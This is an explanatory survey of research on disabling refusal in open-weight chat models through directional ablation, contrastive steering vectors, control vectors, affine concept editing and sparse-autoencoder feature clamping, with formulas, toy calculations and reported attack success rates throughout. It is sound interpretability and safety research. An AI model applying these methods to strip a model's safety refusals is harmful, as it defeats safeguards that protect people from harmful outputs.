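# Disabling refusal in language models with steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

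## What is a refusal inside a model, and how does directional ablation remove it?

A refusal, broadly, is any response in which a chat model such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen declines to do what a prompt asks. When a user asks for help with a crime, for example, the model usually apologises or briefly explains why it won't assist. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests in particular. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can weaken this behaviour without retraining the model by changing the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. The best-known edit of this kind is directional ablation, which deletes one direction from those values. Researchers use it as the baseline for comparing several other edits, both as threats to the safeguards of openly released models and as evidence about how a model represents refusal.

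### Where a refusal arises in the computation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between token positions, and an MLP part, which works on each position separately. Both parts take a token's running vector, called the residual stream, as input and add their output to it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) describes a common transformer design in which the residual stream is the sum of the attention and MLP outputs so far. Its values at a given layer and token are called activations. Because every later layer takes the same sum as input, an early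 change can affect everything computed after it.

The same mechanism produces refusals. Developers first train a base model to continue large amounts of ordinary text. They then fine-tune it on instructions with good answers, and often on comparisons between better and worse answers. When an instruction is harmful, the better answer is a refusal. This training shifts the weights until harmful prompts tend to produce activations that lead to "I'm sorry" or "I can't help" as the next tokens. A company may put separate filters around a hosted model, but the trained refusal has no separate module that one could switch off.

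Editing activations therefore requires access that most users lack. Someone who uses a model through a chat window or a programming interface sends text and gets text back, while the residual stream stays on the provider's machines. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the user runs the computation and can alter it between layers. Ordinary jailbreaks, unlike these edits, use only the prompt to try to prevent a refusal, so they can also work on closed models.

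### Finding a direction and deleting it

To locate refusal in the residual stream, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at a chosen layer and token position, usually near the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They then average the activations for each set and subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean to get the refusal direction. Scaling this direction to length one gives the unit vector r.

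Directional ablation removes from every activation whatever part of it lies along r. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, write the operation in its usual form, where x is the activation before the edit and x' the activation after it:

x' = x − (x·r)r

The dot product x·r is a number that measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that points along r, and subtracting this part from x leaves the rest. In two dimensions, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). The dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is zero. A real activation has thousands of dimensions and loses only one of them. The edit applies at every layer and token position because a later layer could otherwise write the deleted component back into the residual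 stream.

Ablation moves each activation in proportion to the size of its component along r, and leaves an activation with no such component unchanged, whereas adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that the mean activation on harmless prompts also has a component along the refusal direction. Setting that component to zero therefore differs from setting it to its normal value on harmless prompts, and can shift ordinary answers somewhat.

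Developers can also build the deletion into the weights by altering the matrices that write to the residual stream so that none of them can write along r. The altered model needs no intervention while it runs. Practitioners call this version abliteration, and many abliterated models are publicly available.

### The 2024 result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the method famous with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful prompts from four published collections of adversarial requests (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench) and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For each model, they computed candidate directions at different layers and token positions and chose one using a separate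 validation set. They then tested the edit on 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench.

Deleting the one direction sharply reduced refusal in all 13 models. On Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. The researchers also added the direction while a model answered harmless Alpaca requests, which made it refuse those too. Deletion alone could suppress refusal by damaging something else that refusal needs, so the two results together are much stronger evidence that the direction is part of the mechanism.

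It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect on behaviour and left open whether it encodes a decision to refuse or something closer to danger. They also found that it already separated harmful from harmless prompts in base models, before any chat training. This suggests that safety training links refusal to a distinction the model has largely learned from ordinary text. They tested only open models from 2024 or earlier, and they chose the direction using heuristics that may well miss better directions. Joad and colleagues have since challenged the "single direction" in the paper's title, with evidence that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

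Researchers still use this recipe. Cheng and colleagues took their prompts from the same collections, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the means and 32 of each for validation, and steered refusal in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 models. It is not yet clear whether newer models generally resist it better. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open models. After direction-based removal, the newer release kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. The result depended on the pair, the method and the limit on how far an edit could shift the model's predictions for the first token of an answer, and in one family it also depended on the source of the test prompts. Developers can also train against the edit. In an earlier experiment that Young reviews, training Llama 3 8B while its refusal direction was ablated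 cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Defences designed to stop harmful fine-tuning were far less effective, and a strong form of abliteration succeeded against them in 79% to 98% of attempts on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Counting refusals and counting compliance

All of these percentages depend on what the researchers counted. One method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts the answer as a refusal if it contains one. This needs almost no computation and gives the same result every time, which helps explain its popularity. *JailbreakEval* (2024), a toolkit published with a survey of how researchers judge jailbreaks, found it to be the second most used method, at 23.1%. Each study had its own list of phrases, so even phrase counts from two studies may not be comparable.

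A safety classifier instead labels an answer by its content. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned for moderation, to label answers safe or unsafe, and reported the results next to their phrase counts. Only 1% of the edited Llama 3 8B's answers contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard labelled 15% of them safe. At least 14% of the answers were therefore labelled safe even though they contained no refusal phrase.

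That gap is the reason to distinguish harmful compliance from the absence of refusal. Harmful compliance means an answer that coherently carries out a harmful request. An answer can contain no apology and still not comply, because it changes the subject, repeats the question, is too vague to be useful or is nonsense. Nonsense is a particular concern with edits to activations, since a strong enough edit will stop a model from refusing by stopping it from writing sensible text at all. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) documents this problem in a Llama model under a very strong edit. Phrase matching counted the garbled answers as successes, and Llama Guard often labelled them unsafe, even though it classifies answers by their content. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier correctly rejected the examples printed in the study.

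HarmBench's classifier receives the harmful request along with the answer and checks whether the answer does what the request describes. StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) checked these and four other judges against human labels. On 400 answers of mixed kinds, StrongREJECT agreed with the humans 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The best judge, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each one, reached 92.3%. A second test set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals, and human annotators had marked only 73 as successful jailbreaks. Counting every non-refusal as a success would therefore have overstated the number of successes more than fourfold. Those answers came from jailbreak prompts given to GPT-4o mini, so the proportion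 does not carry over to models with edited activations.

Some researchers detect refusals with a classifier instead of matching phrases. Young and Joad and colleagues both use WildGuard, which labels an answer as refusal or compliance whatever its wording. In an earlier comparison with human labels that Young cites, phrase matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and language-model judges fine-tuned for the task about 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In Young's experiments, phrase counts matched WildGuard's on average across the edited models, but the two differed by about 7 percentage points for a given model. A difference of a few points between two edits is therefore weak evidence if it was measured by phrase matching alone. WildGuard has also not been validated against human labels on edited models.

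Models can also refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. This is called over-refusal. XSTest was designed largely to detect it, and contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous alongside unsafe ones. Joad and colleagues report both a refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. When they deleted a direction computed from safety-related prompts, over-refusal dropped towards zero. An edit that makes a model refuse less can therefore look like an improvement on harmless prompts, even though the same change is dangerous on harmful ones.

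### Checking what else the edit changes

An edit that removes refusal may also make a model worse at other tasks, so researchers check for this with a few standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects and mainly tests knowledge. GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems that take several steps, so a small early mistake can make the final answer wrong. Researchers also measure loss on ordinary text, which rises when the model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next. Arditi and colleagues used all three and found that ablation left MMLU and GSM8K scores close to the originals for most models.

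None of these tests measures how well the model performs the harmful tasks it has stopped refusing. Young cites a study of security tasks in which deleting one vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score for task performance rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. There is also no reliable shortcut for measuring capability. One popular shortcut compares the probabilities that the edited and original models assign to the first token of an answer, but in Young's experiments a small difference in these probabilities did not guarantee a small loss of capability.

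### The three alternatives

Contrastive activation addition averages the differences between activations over many pairs of contrasting texts, then adds or subtracts the resulting steering vector in the residual stream. Representation engineering steers the model along a control vector chosen to track a concept such as harmlessness. This vector is often the main axis along which activation differences vary. Clamping holds the features associated with refusal at a chosen value, whatever the prompt. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

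## How do contrastive steering vectors and control vectors weaken refusal?

Contrastive activation addition and representation engineering both get their vectors by comparing a model's activations on contrasting texts, such as a refusal and a compliant answer. Both are forms of dense steering, meaning they act on the full activation instead of through sparse-autoencoder features.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

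The simplest version needs only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) named it activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They take a pair such as "Love" and "Hate", pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract the second prompt's activations at a chosen layer from the first's. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient, which sets the strength of the edit, and add the result to the activations of a new prompt at the same layer. When they applied a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, more than 90% of its completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

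Their main experiments covered topic, sentiment and toxic language, not refusal. A vector built from a single pair is also noisy, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment and the vector contains all of those differences.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers often cite the work under the name Rimsky.) Each of their refusal pairs uses one question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which refuses while the other complies. Both texts in the pair contain the question and both answers, and differ only in the letter at the end. The researchers record the activation a at that letter, and average the differences over all n questions:

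v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, refusing letter) − a(question, complying letter)]

The subtraction cancels out everything the two texts share. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by answer letter, and this difference cancels across the pairs only if the refusing answer is A about as often as it is B. They also found that in Llama 2 7B Chat, activations for refusing and complying answers formed visibly distinct groups from about a third of the way through the layers, with the separation appearing suddenly from one layer to the next.

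Averaging many differences gives the same result as subtracting one average from another, so CAA uses the same formula as the refusal direction. The two vectors differ only because they are computed from different texts.

These methods weaken refusal by subtracting v at a single layer, but they differ in which tokens they edit. Activation addition changes some positions in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues edit every position after the user's prompt, so the model processes the request normally and is steered only while it writes the answer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which extends the same method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, adds the vector at every position, including those in the request.

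### What the first experiments found about refusal

Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. They computed the vector from 408 pairs and tested it on 50 other questions. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing option an average probability of 0.78. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, and adding it raised it to 0.86. Steering had a larger effect on the 7B version, lowering the probability from 0.74 to 0.42 or raising it to 0.89. Steering also added to the effect of instructions. When a system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) told the 13B model never to refuse, subtracting the vector lowered the probability from 0.74 to 0.41.

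Steering at the same strength hardly changed free-form answers. GPT-4 rated refusal in the 7B model's answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.62 without steering, 4.60 after subtracting the vector and 4.62 after adding it. Stronger steering made the text worse.

The flat result may be due to the test as much as the method. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on the complying options, which lowered the probability of the refusing option to 0.00 but the free-form score only to 4.34. Some of the questions had little to do with harm. In one printed example, the question was which planet the model liked best. The model denied having preferences when the vector was added, and called itself a space enthusiast and chose Earth when it was subtracted.

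These experiments show that the vector shifts a model's choice between a refusing and a complying option. They are weak evidence about whether it makes a model write out a harmful answer. The multiple-choice format may also affect refusal on its own. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues that a model refuses less when it has to reply with a letter.

### Control vectors from principal components

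In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treat reading a concept from a model's activations and controlling the model with it as separate problems. To read a concept, they put texts in which it varies into a template, record the activations and look for a direction that tracks the concept. They call this direction a reading vector, and it serves as a control vector when used to steer the model.

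For harmfulness, they ran Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, on 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They paired each harmful instruction with a benign one and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most, to the differences and kept the first axis.

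Principal component analysis normally measures variation around the average. If every difference pointed the same way, from harmless to harmful, their shared direction would be part of the average and would be removed with it. Zou and colleagues' general method reverses the sign of every second difference, which makes the shared direction the main axis of variation. Either end of that axis could be the "harmful" one, so one needs a few known examples to tell which it is.

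Panickssery and colleagues note from earlier work that the first component and the mean difference are often similar. The two can diverge when the pairs vary strongly in something other than the concept. For example, AdvBench and ShareGPT prompts may well differ in length and style, and the first component, as the axis of greatest variation, could partly reflect those differences.

Zou and colleagues list three ways to apply a vector v to an activation x:

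- addition or subtraction, x' = x ± v
- a piece-wise operation, x' = x + sign(x·v)v
- projection, x' = x − (x·v / ‖v‖²)v

Projection is the operation used in directional ablation, written for a vector of any length. The piecewise operation adds the vector v if the activation points towards the concept and subtracts v if it points away. With a harmfulness vector, this pushes the activations of harmful and harmless prompts further apart.

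They used the harmfulness vector to strengthen refusal. On 500 new instructions, half of them harmful, the unedited Vicuna-13B refused 99% of the harmful ones and followed 94% of the harmless ones. An adversarial suffix, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusals, cut refusals of harmful instructions to 16%. Adding the vector raised this to 81%, and the piece-wise operation raised it to 83%. Without the suffix, the share of harmless instructions that the model followed fell from 94% to 86% with addition and to 88% with the piece-wise operation, so over-refusal roughly doubled.

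This experiment did not test whether subtracting a harmfulness vector reduces refusal, though that is plausible if adding it increases refusal. In the same paper, Zou and colleagues extracted vectors for emotions from Llama 2 13B Chat, using short scenarios written by GPT-4. The unedited model complied with none of 500 harmful instructions. Adding the sadness vector did not change this, but adding the happiness vector raised compliance to 100%. In their printed example, the reply to a violent request is mostly exclamations of delight, so the 100% may include many answers that would not help anyone cause harm. Even so, the result shows that a vector can weaken refusal without being extracted from examples of refusal.

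Zou and colleagues warn that a fixed vector that accurately detects a concept is not necessarily good for controlling it. They got stronger effects from contrast vectors, which they compute anew for each input by running the model on it with two opposing prompts and subtracting the activations. This requires extra computation for every answer, so they also trained small additions to the model's weights to imitate the effect.

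### What each contrast isolates

In a chat model, harmful prompts and refusals usually occur together, so a vector can represent either. A vector computed by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts uses activations from before the answer begins. It can include the model's recognition of harm, the typical topics and wording of harmful requests, and the first steps towards refusing. Zou and colleagues' reading vector clearly tracked recognition of harm, because it still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy when jailbreaks had stopped the model from refusing.

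CAA uses the same request on both sides of each pair, so most of what makes the request harmful cancels out. This leaves the difference between refusing and complying, along with any difference in how the two kinds of answer read. Panickssery and colleagues compared the activation at each token with their refusal vector in one answer where Llama 2 refused to help break into a friend's Instagram account. Activations on phrases such as "I cannot help" aligned with the vector. Those on words describing the break-in pointed the opposite way, whereas a vector for harmfulness would presumably align with them.

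Researchers can also sort prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* does this with BeaverTails, a public collection of safety-related questions, subtracting the mean activation on prompts that the model did not refuse from the mean on prompts that it refused. A harmful request that the model answers therefore falls on the "not refused" side, whereas a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts would group it with the harmful ones. Most refused prompts are still harmful, however, so the vector still mixes harmfulness with refusal. The paper tests the vector by adding it on questions that the model had answered and removing it on questions that the model had refused.

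### Subtracting a vector and deleting a direction

One can subtract the vector v or ablate its direction r, which is v scaled to length one, regardless of which contrast produced v. Subtraction shifts the activations equally for every prompt, while the effect of ablation depends on the prompt.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and only the third relates to refusal. Averaged over many prompts, the third coordinate is 8 for harmful prompts and 2 for harmless ones, while each of the other two has the same average for both kinds of prompt. The mean difference is then v = (0, 0, 6), and r = (0, 0, 1). One harmful prompt has activation (3, 1, 8), and one harmless prompt has (1, 4, 2).

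Subtracting v gives (3, 1, 2) for the harmful prompt. Its third coordinate now looks like that of a harmless prompt, so the model should be less likely to refuse. The harmless prompt becomes (1, 4, −4), with a third coordinate that may never have occurred in training. Subtraction moves both prompts by 6. Ablation gives (3, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0), which moves the harmful prompt by 8 and the harmless one by only 2, and leaves no difference between them along r.

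Subtraction also preserves differences among harmful prompts. A prompt with a third coordinate of 12 would end up at 6, still closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one, and the model might still refuse it. Subtracting a larger multiple of v would fix this, but would move harmless prompts even further from their original positions. Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of the input, and subtraction likewise applies the same change to every prompt.

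Arditi and colleagues tested this difference in an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by comparing subtraction of the mean difference at one layer with ablation at every layer. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a study of how to reduce over-refusal, adds a vector at one layer to increase refusal and ablates it at all layers to remove refusal.

Ablation and subtraction removed refusal about equally well across the 13 models. On Llama 3 8B, their phrase counts were the same, and Llama Guard labelled only one percentage point more answers safe after subtraction than after ablation. The edits differed much more on harmless text. Arditi and colleagues had each original model answer 100 everyday instructions, then measured the edited model's loss on those answers. For Llama 3 8B, the loss was 0.195 before editing, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after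 subtraction. Ablation typically lowered the probability of each original token by about 2%, and subtraction lowered it by about 22%. Subtraction raised the loss more than ablation did in every model. In a plot of Gemma 7B's activations, as in the toy example, harmful prompts moved to where harmless ones normally lie, and harmless prompts moved far outside their usual range.

On the reference answers that come with the Alpaca instructions, however, four of the five Llama models had slightly lower loss after subtraction than after ablation. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the vector at only one strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage a weaker subtraction would have avoided.

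### An affine edit that combines the two

Ablation changes the activations of harmless prompts only slightly if their normal component along r is small, but not otherwise. In the toy example, suppose the third coordinate averages 58 for harmful prompts and 52 for harmless ones. The mean difference is still 6, so subtraction still moves every activation by 6, but ablation now moves them by 58 and 52 on average, almost certainly to values the model cannot use.

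Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that ablation wrongly treats zero as the natural state in which a behaviour is absent. They propose measuring refusal from a reference point instead. This makes it an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Their edit, affine concept editing, uses the mean activation on harmless prompts, m, as the reference point:

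x' = x − (x·r)r + (m·r)r + αv

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third restores the component that harmless prompts normally have, and the last adds a chosen multiple of the mean difference. Every activation ends up with the harmless average along r when α = 0, and with the harmful average when α = 1. Marshall and colleagues derive the length of v from these two requirements, which makes v equal to the difference between the two means. CAA uses only x and the last term.

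The table shows the component along r after each edit, first for the original toy example and then for the version with a large offset. The affine edit uses α = 0.

| Edit | Harmful, 8 | Harmless, 2 | Harmful, 58 | Harmless, 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract v | 2 | −4 | 52 | 46 |
| Ablate r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine edit | 2 | 2 | 52 | 52 |

Only the affine edit leaves an average harmless prompt exactly where it was in both versions.

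Marshall and colleagues tested their edit on ten open models, using harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Llama 3 70B judged whether each answer was a refusal. They wanted each value of α to produce the same behaviour whatever the prompt. CAA cannot do this well because it does not adjust for how much refusal a prompt already provokes. On Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts were much closer under the affine edit than under CAA, but they still differed, and α worked best slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. LEACE, a more elaborate method for erasing a concept from activations, did not help and often made control worse. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be imperfect, or that deleting one direction may not fully erase the concept.

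The clearest evidence for the correction came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Ablation made it produce strings of unrelated characters, while the affine edit produced coherent text that began to comply with a harmful request. The researchers inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2, as the offset explanation predicts. However, this is only one model, and a judge that checks for refusals does not measure harmful compliance.

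### How much the examples matter

All of these edits depend on the texts used to build the vector. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found substantial limitations even on prompts similar to those texts. For some concepts, spurious biases strongly affected how well steering worked on a given input. Such a bias might be an accidental link between a behaviour and an answer letter. Vectors often worked on differently worded prompts, but for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. On some inputs, steering had the opposite of the intended effect, which researchers call anti-steering.

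*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the examples that predict how well steering works. The first is how well the activations of the two opposing groups separate. The second is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) If two pairs both differ by (1, 0), their mean is (1, 0) and agreement is 1. If they differ by (1, 2) and (1, −2), the mean is still (1, 0), but it describes neither pair well, and agreement is only about 0.45. The paper also compares vectors from seven variations of the prompts and finds a statistically significant link between both properties and how well steering works. Researchers can therefore check a set of examples before steering with it, but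 because the link is a correlation, improving either property may not improve the vector.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) used the same method to compute a refusal vector from each of seven safety datasets, with 128 examples with refusals and 128 with compliant answers per dataset. They scaled every vector to the same length and tested it at a range of strengths on Tülu-3-8B, a chat model with public training data, and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They subtracted the vector on harmful prompts and added it on benign ones, and a language model judged the answers.

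Their steerability score is the share of prompts where a vector produced the intended change at one or more strengths without the text degenerating. It excludes prompts where the model already behaved as intended, and weights removing and inducing refusal equally. The table lists the results.

| Dataset | In Tülu's training data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
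| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, left-out part | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, training part | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

The choice of dataset alone moved the score by 0.26 on Tülu and 0.29 on Llama. The scores also overstate how well a vector would do at one fixed strength, because a prompt counts if it changes at any one of the strengths, and different prompts may need different ones.

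Bodin and colleagues proposed that a model's own fine-tuning data should give the best vectors. Their mathematical argument assumes that activations on this data form a symmetric, stretched cloud, and that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's main axes separates refused from answered prompts. By symmetry, the means of the two groups then differ only along that axis, so the difference between the means gives the shortest route across the boundary. Real activations may not meet these conditions.

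The experiment supports the proposal only weakly. The three datasets from Tülu's training mixture average 0.957 on Tülu, compared with 0.891 for the four others, but without Do-Not-Answer the others average 0.945. HH-RLHF came second on both models, although neither is known to have trained on it. CoCoNot provides the closest comparison because only part of it was in Tülu's training data, and the part left out did marginally better. The datasets also ranked in nearly the same order on Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of them. The content of the examples therefore seems to matter more than whether the model trained on them.

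Vectors that steer refusal effectively in the same model can point in different directions. Cheng and colleagues compared a mean-difference vector with vectors they had trained to steer refusal, and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, even though the vectors acted through largely the same parts of the network.

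## How does clamping sparse-autoencoder features weaken refusal?

A steering vector can mix refusal with subject matter and writing style. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into parts called features, so a researcher can look for the features involved in refusal and change only those. This can be more precise than using a steering vector, but only if the SAE has learned suitable features and the researcher can find them.

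### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It makes a single coordinate of the residual stream hard to interpret, because many unrelated concepts contribute to it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to get around this by using a dictionary with many more features than the activation has dimensions. It is a network with one hidden layer, trained on activations recorded from the model.

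The standard design has an encoder and a decoder. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used it for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix, adds learned constants and applies a function σ that sets low values to zero. The result, the code z, has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one token. He et al. trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for their smallest model, aiming for 80 or 160 active features per token.

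The decoder turns the code back into an activation. Each feature j has a decoder vector d_j, which is one column of W_dec, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the decoder vectors of the active features, each multiplied by its strength z_j, plus the constant b_dec. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on active features)

The squared distance between x and x̂ favours accurate reconstruction, the penalty favours using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some SAEs penalise the total strength of the active features. Others, including those of He and colleagues, penalise the number of active features and learn a threshold for each feature, below which it counts as inactive. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

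This loss has no term for refusal or any other concept. After training, a person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and describing what they have in common. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ contains whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

### Four edits that go by the name of clamping

Once researchers have a feature j that seems to be involved in refusal, they can change its value in the sparse code, decode the result and let the model continue. Researchers use "clamping" for several such edits, but strictly it means only fixing the feature at a chosen value c. Feature ablation fixes it at zero. Other edits multiply the feature's current value by a constant k, or add a fixed multiple a of its decoder vector to the activation.

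The decoder is linear apart from its constant, so if the reconstruction error is added back after the edit, changing z_j moves the activation by exactly the change in z_j times d_j. The table gives this movement for each edit. The last two columns show the feature's new value for a harmful prompt on which it starts at 5 and a harmless prompt on which it is inactive.

| Edit | Change to the activation | Harmful, 5 | Harmless, 0 |
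|---|---|---|---|
| Fix at c = −2 | (c − z_j)d_j | −2 | −2 |
| Set to zero | −z_j d_j | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by k = −2 | (k − 1)z_j d_j | −10 | 0 |
| Add a·d_j, with a = −5 | a·d_j | 0 | −5 |

Only setting the feature to zero and multiplying it leave the harmless prompt unchanged. Fixing the feature at any value other than zero moves every prompt on which it is inactive, and adding the decoder vector moves every prompt by the same amount. (In the last row, −5 describes how far the activation moves. Encoding the edited activation again need not give −5, because the encoder never produces negative values.)

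To weaken refusal, researchers often clamp features to negative values. This removes a feature's contribution and also pushes the activation in the direction opposite to the feature's decoder vector. The SAE never produced negative feature values in training, so there is less reason to expect the result to resemble a normal activation.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues weakened refusal by multiplying features by a negative constant. Multiplication had little effect when they tried to make the models refuse harmless instructions, because refusal features are nearly or completely inactive on such prompts. They instead fixed the features at positive values, which induced refusal in both of their models.

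Setting a feature to zero resembles directional ablation but removes a different amount. Suppose activations have two dimensions and an SAE has three features with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), where the third is the refusal feature. A harmless prompt has code (3, 2, 0), which decodes to the activation (3, 2), ignoring the decoder bias and reconstruction error. Setting the refusal feature to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Directional ablation would still remove the activation's component of 3.4 along (0.6, 0.8), which comes from the other two features.

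A harmful prompt with code (1, 0, 5) decodes to (4, 4), whose component along the refusal vector is 5.6. Ablation removes all of it, while zeroing the feature removes 5 and leaves the 0.6 that the other active feature contributes. The SAE edit therefore changes harmless prompts less, but it can leave part of the refusal signal if other features carry some of it.

Adding a decoder vector, by contrast, is ordinary dense steering. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) prove this for any fixed shift of the SAE's code, including one that changes hundreds of features at once. The SAE's reconstruction cancels out of the formula, leaving x' = x + v, where x is the original activation and v is the same for every token. On four chat models, shifting the code and adding v directly gave activations that differed by less than one part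 in a million on average, but running the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long per token. For such an edit, the SAE helps only to choose the vector, which is then applied exactly as in contrastive activation addition.

### Why the reconstruction error goes back in

The easiest way to edit a feature is to change its activation, decode the result, and pass it to the next layer. This discards the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the model loses information even if the researcher changes no feature.

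Yeo and colleagues measured the damage from reconstruction in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 activations. They replaced the activations at each of five layers in turn with unedited reconstructions. The model's loss on its own answers to everyday instructions rose from 0.299 to between 0.424 and 0.478, depending on the layer. In a closely related test, deleting the refusal direction raised the loss only from 0.291 to 0.337. Without a correction, reconstruction could easily do more damage than the edit.

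Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual correction, which is to compute the error e = x − x̂, fix the chosen feature's value in the code, and add e to the decoded result. They take the procedure from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model, and changed its behaviour by amplifying or dampening them. That work did much to popularise feature steering.

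Any part of the refusal direction that the SAE's dictionary fails to capture stays in the error e. Adding e back returns that part to the residual stream unchanged, so clamping features does not remove it. A weak result can therefore mean that the feature does not matter for refusal, or that the SAE missed much of what matters.

### Choosing the features

Each layer has tens of thousands of features, so choosing which to edit matters at least as much as how to edit them. One approach is to look for features that are active while a model refuses. He and colleagues ran their models on a harmful request followed by a refusal, kept the activations on the words of the refusal, and measured how often and how strongly each feature was active there. They took the method from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues clamped refusal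 features at high values to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more.

This needs very little data, but features for apology, politeness or first-person statements would also be active on a refusal. Comparing activations on two sets of prompts helps to exclude features that are active on everything. Yeo and colleagues tested a version that compares harmful with harmless prompts and keeps the features whose peak activation differs most. Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, also select features by contrast, and criticise earlier work for lacking a systematic way to choose them.

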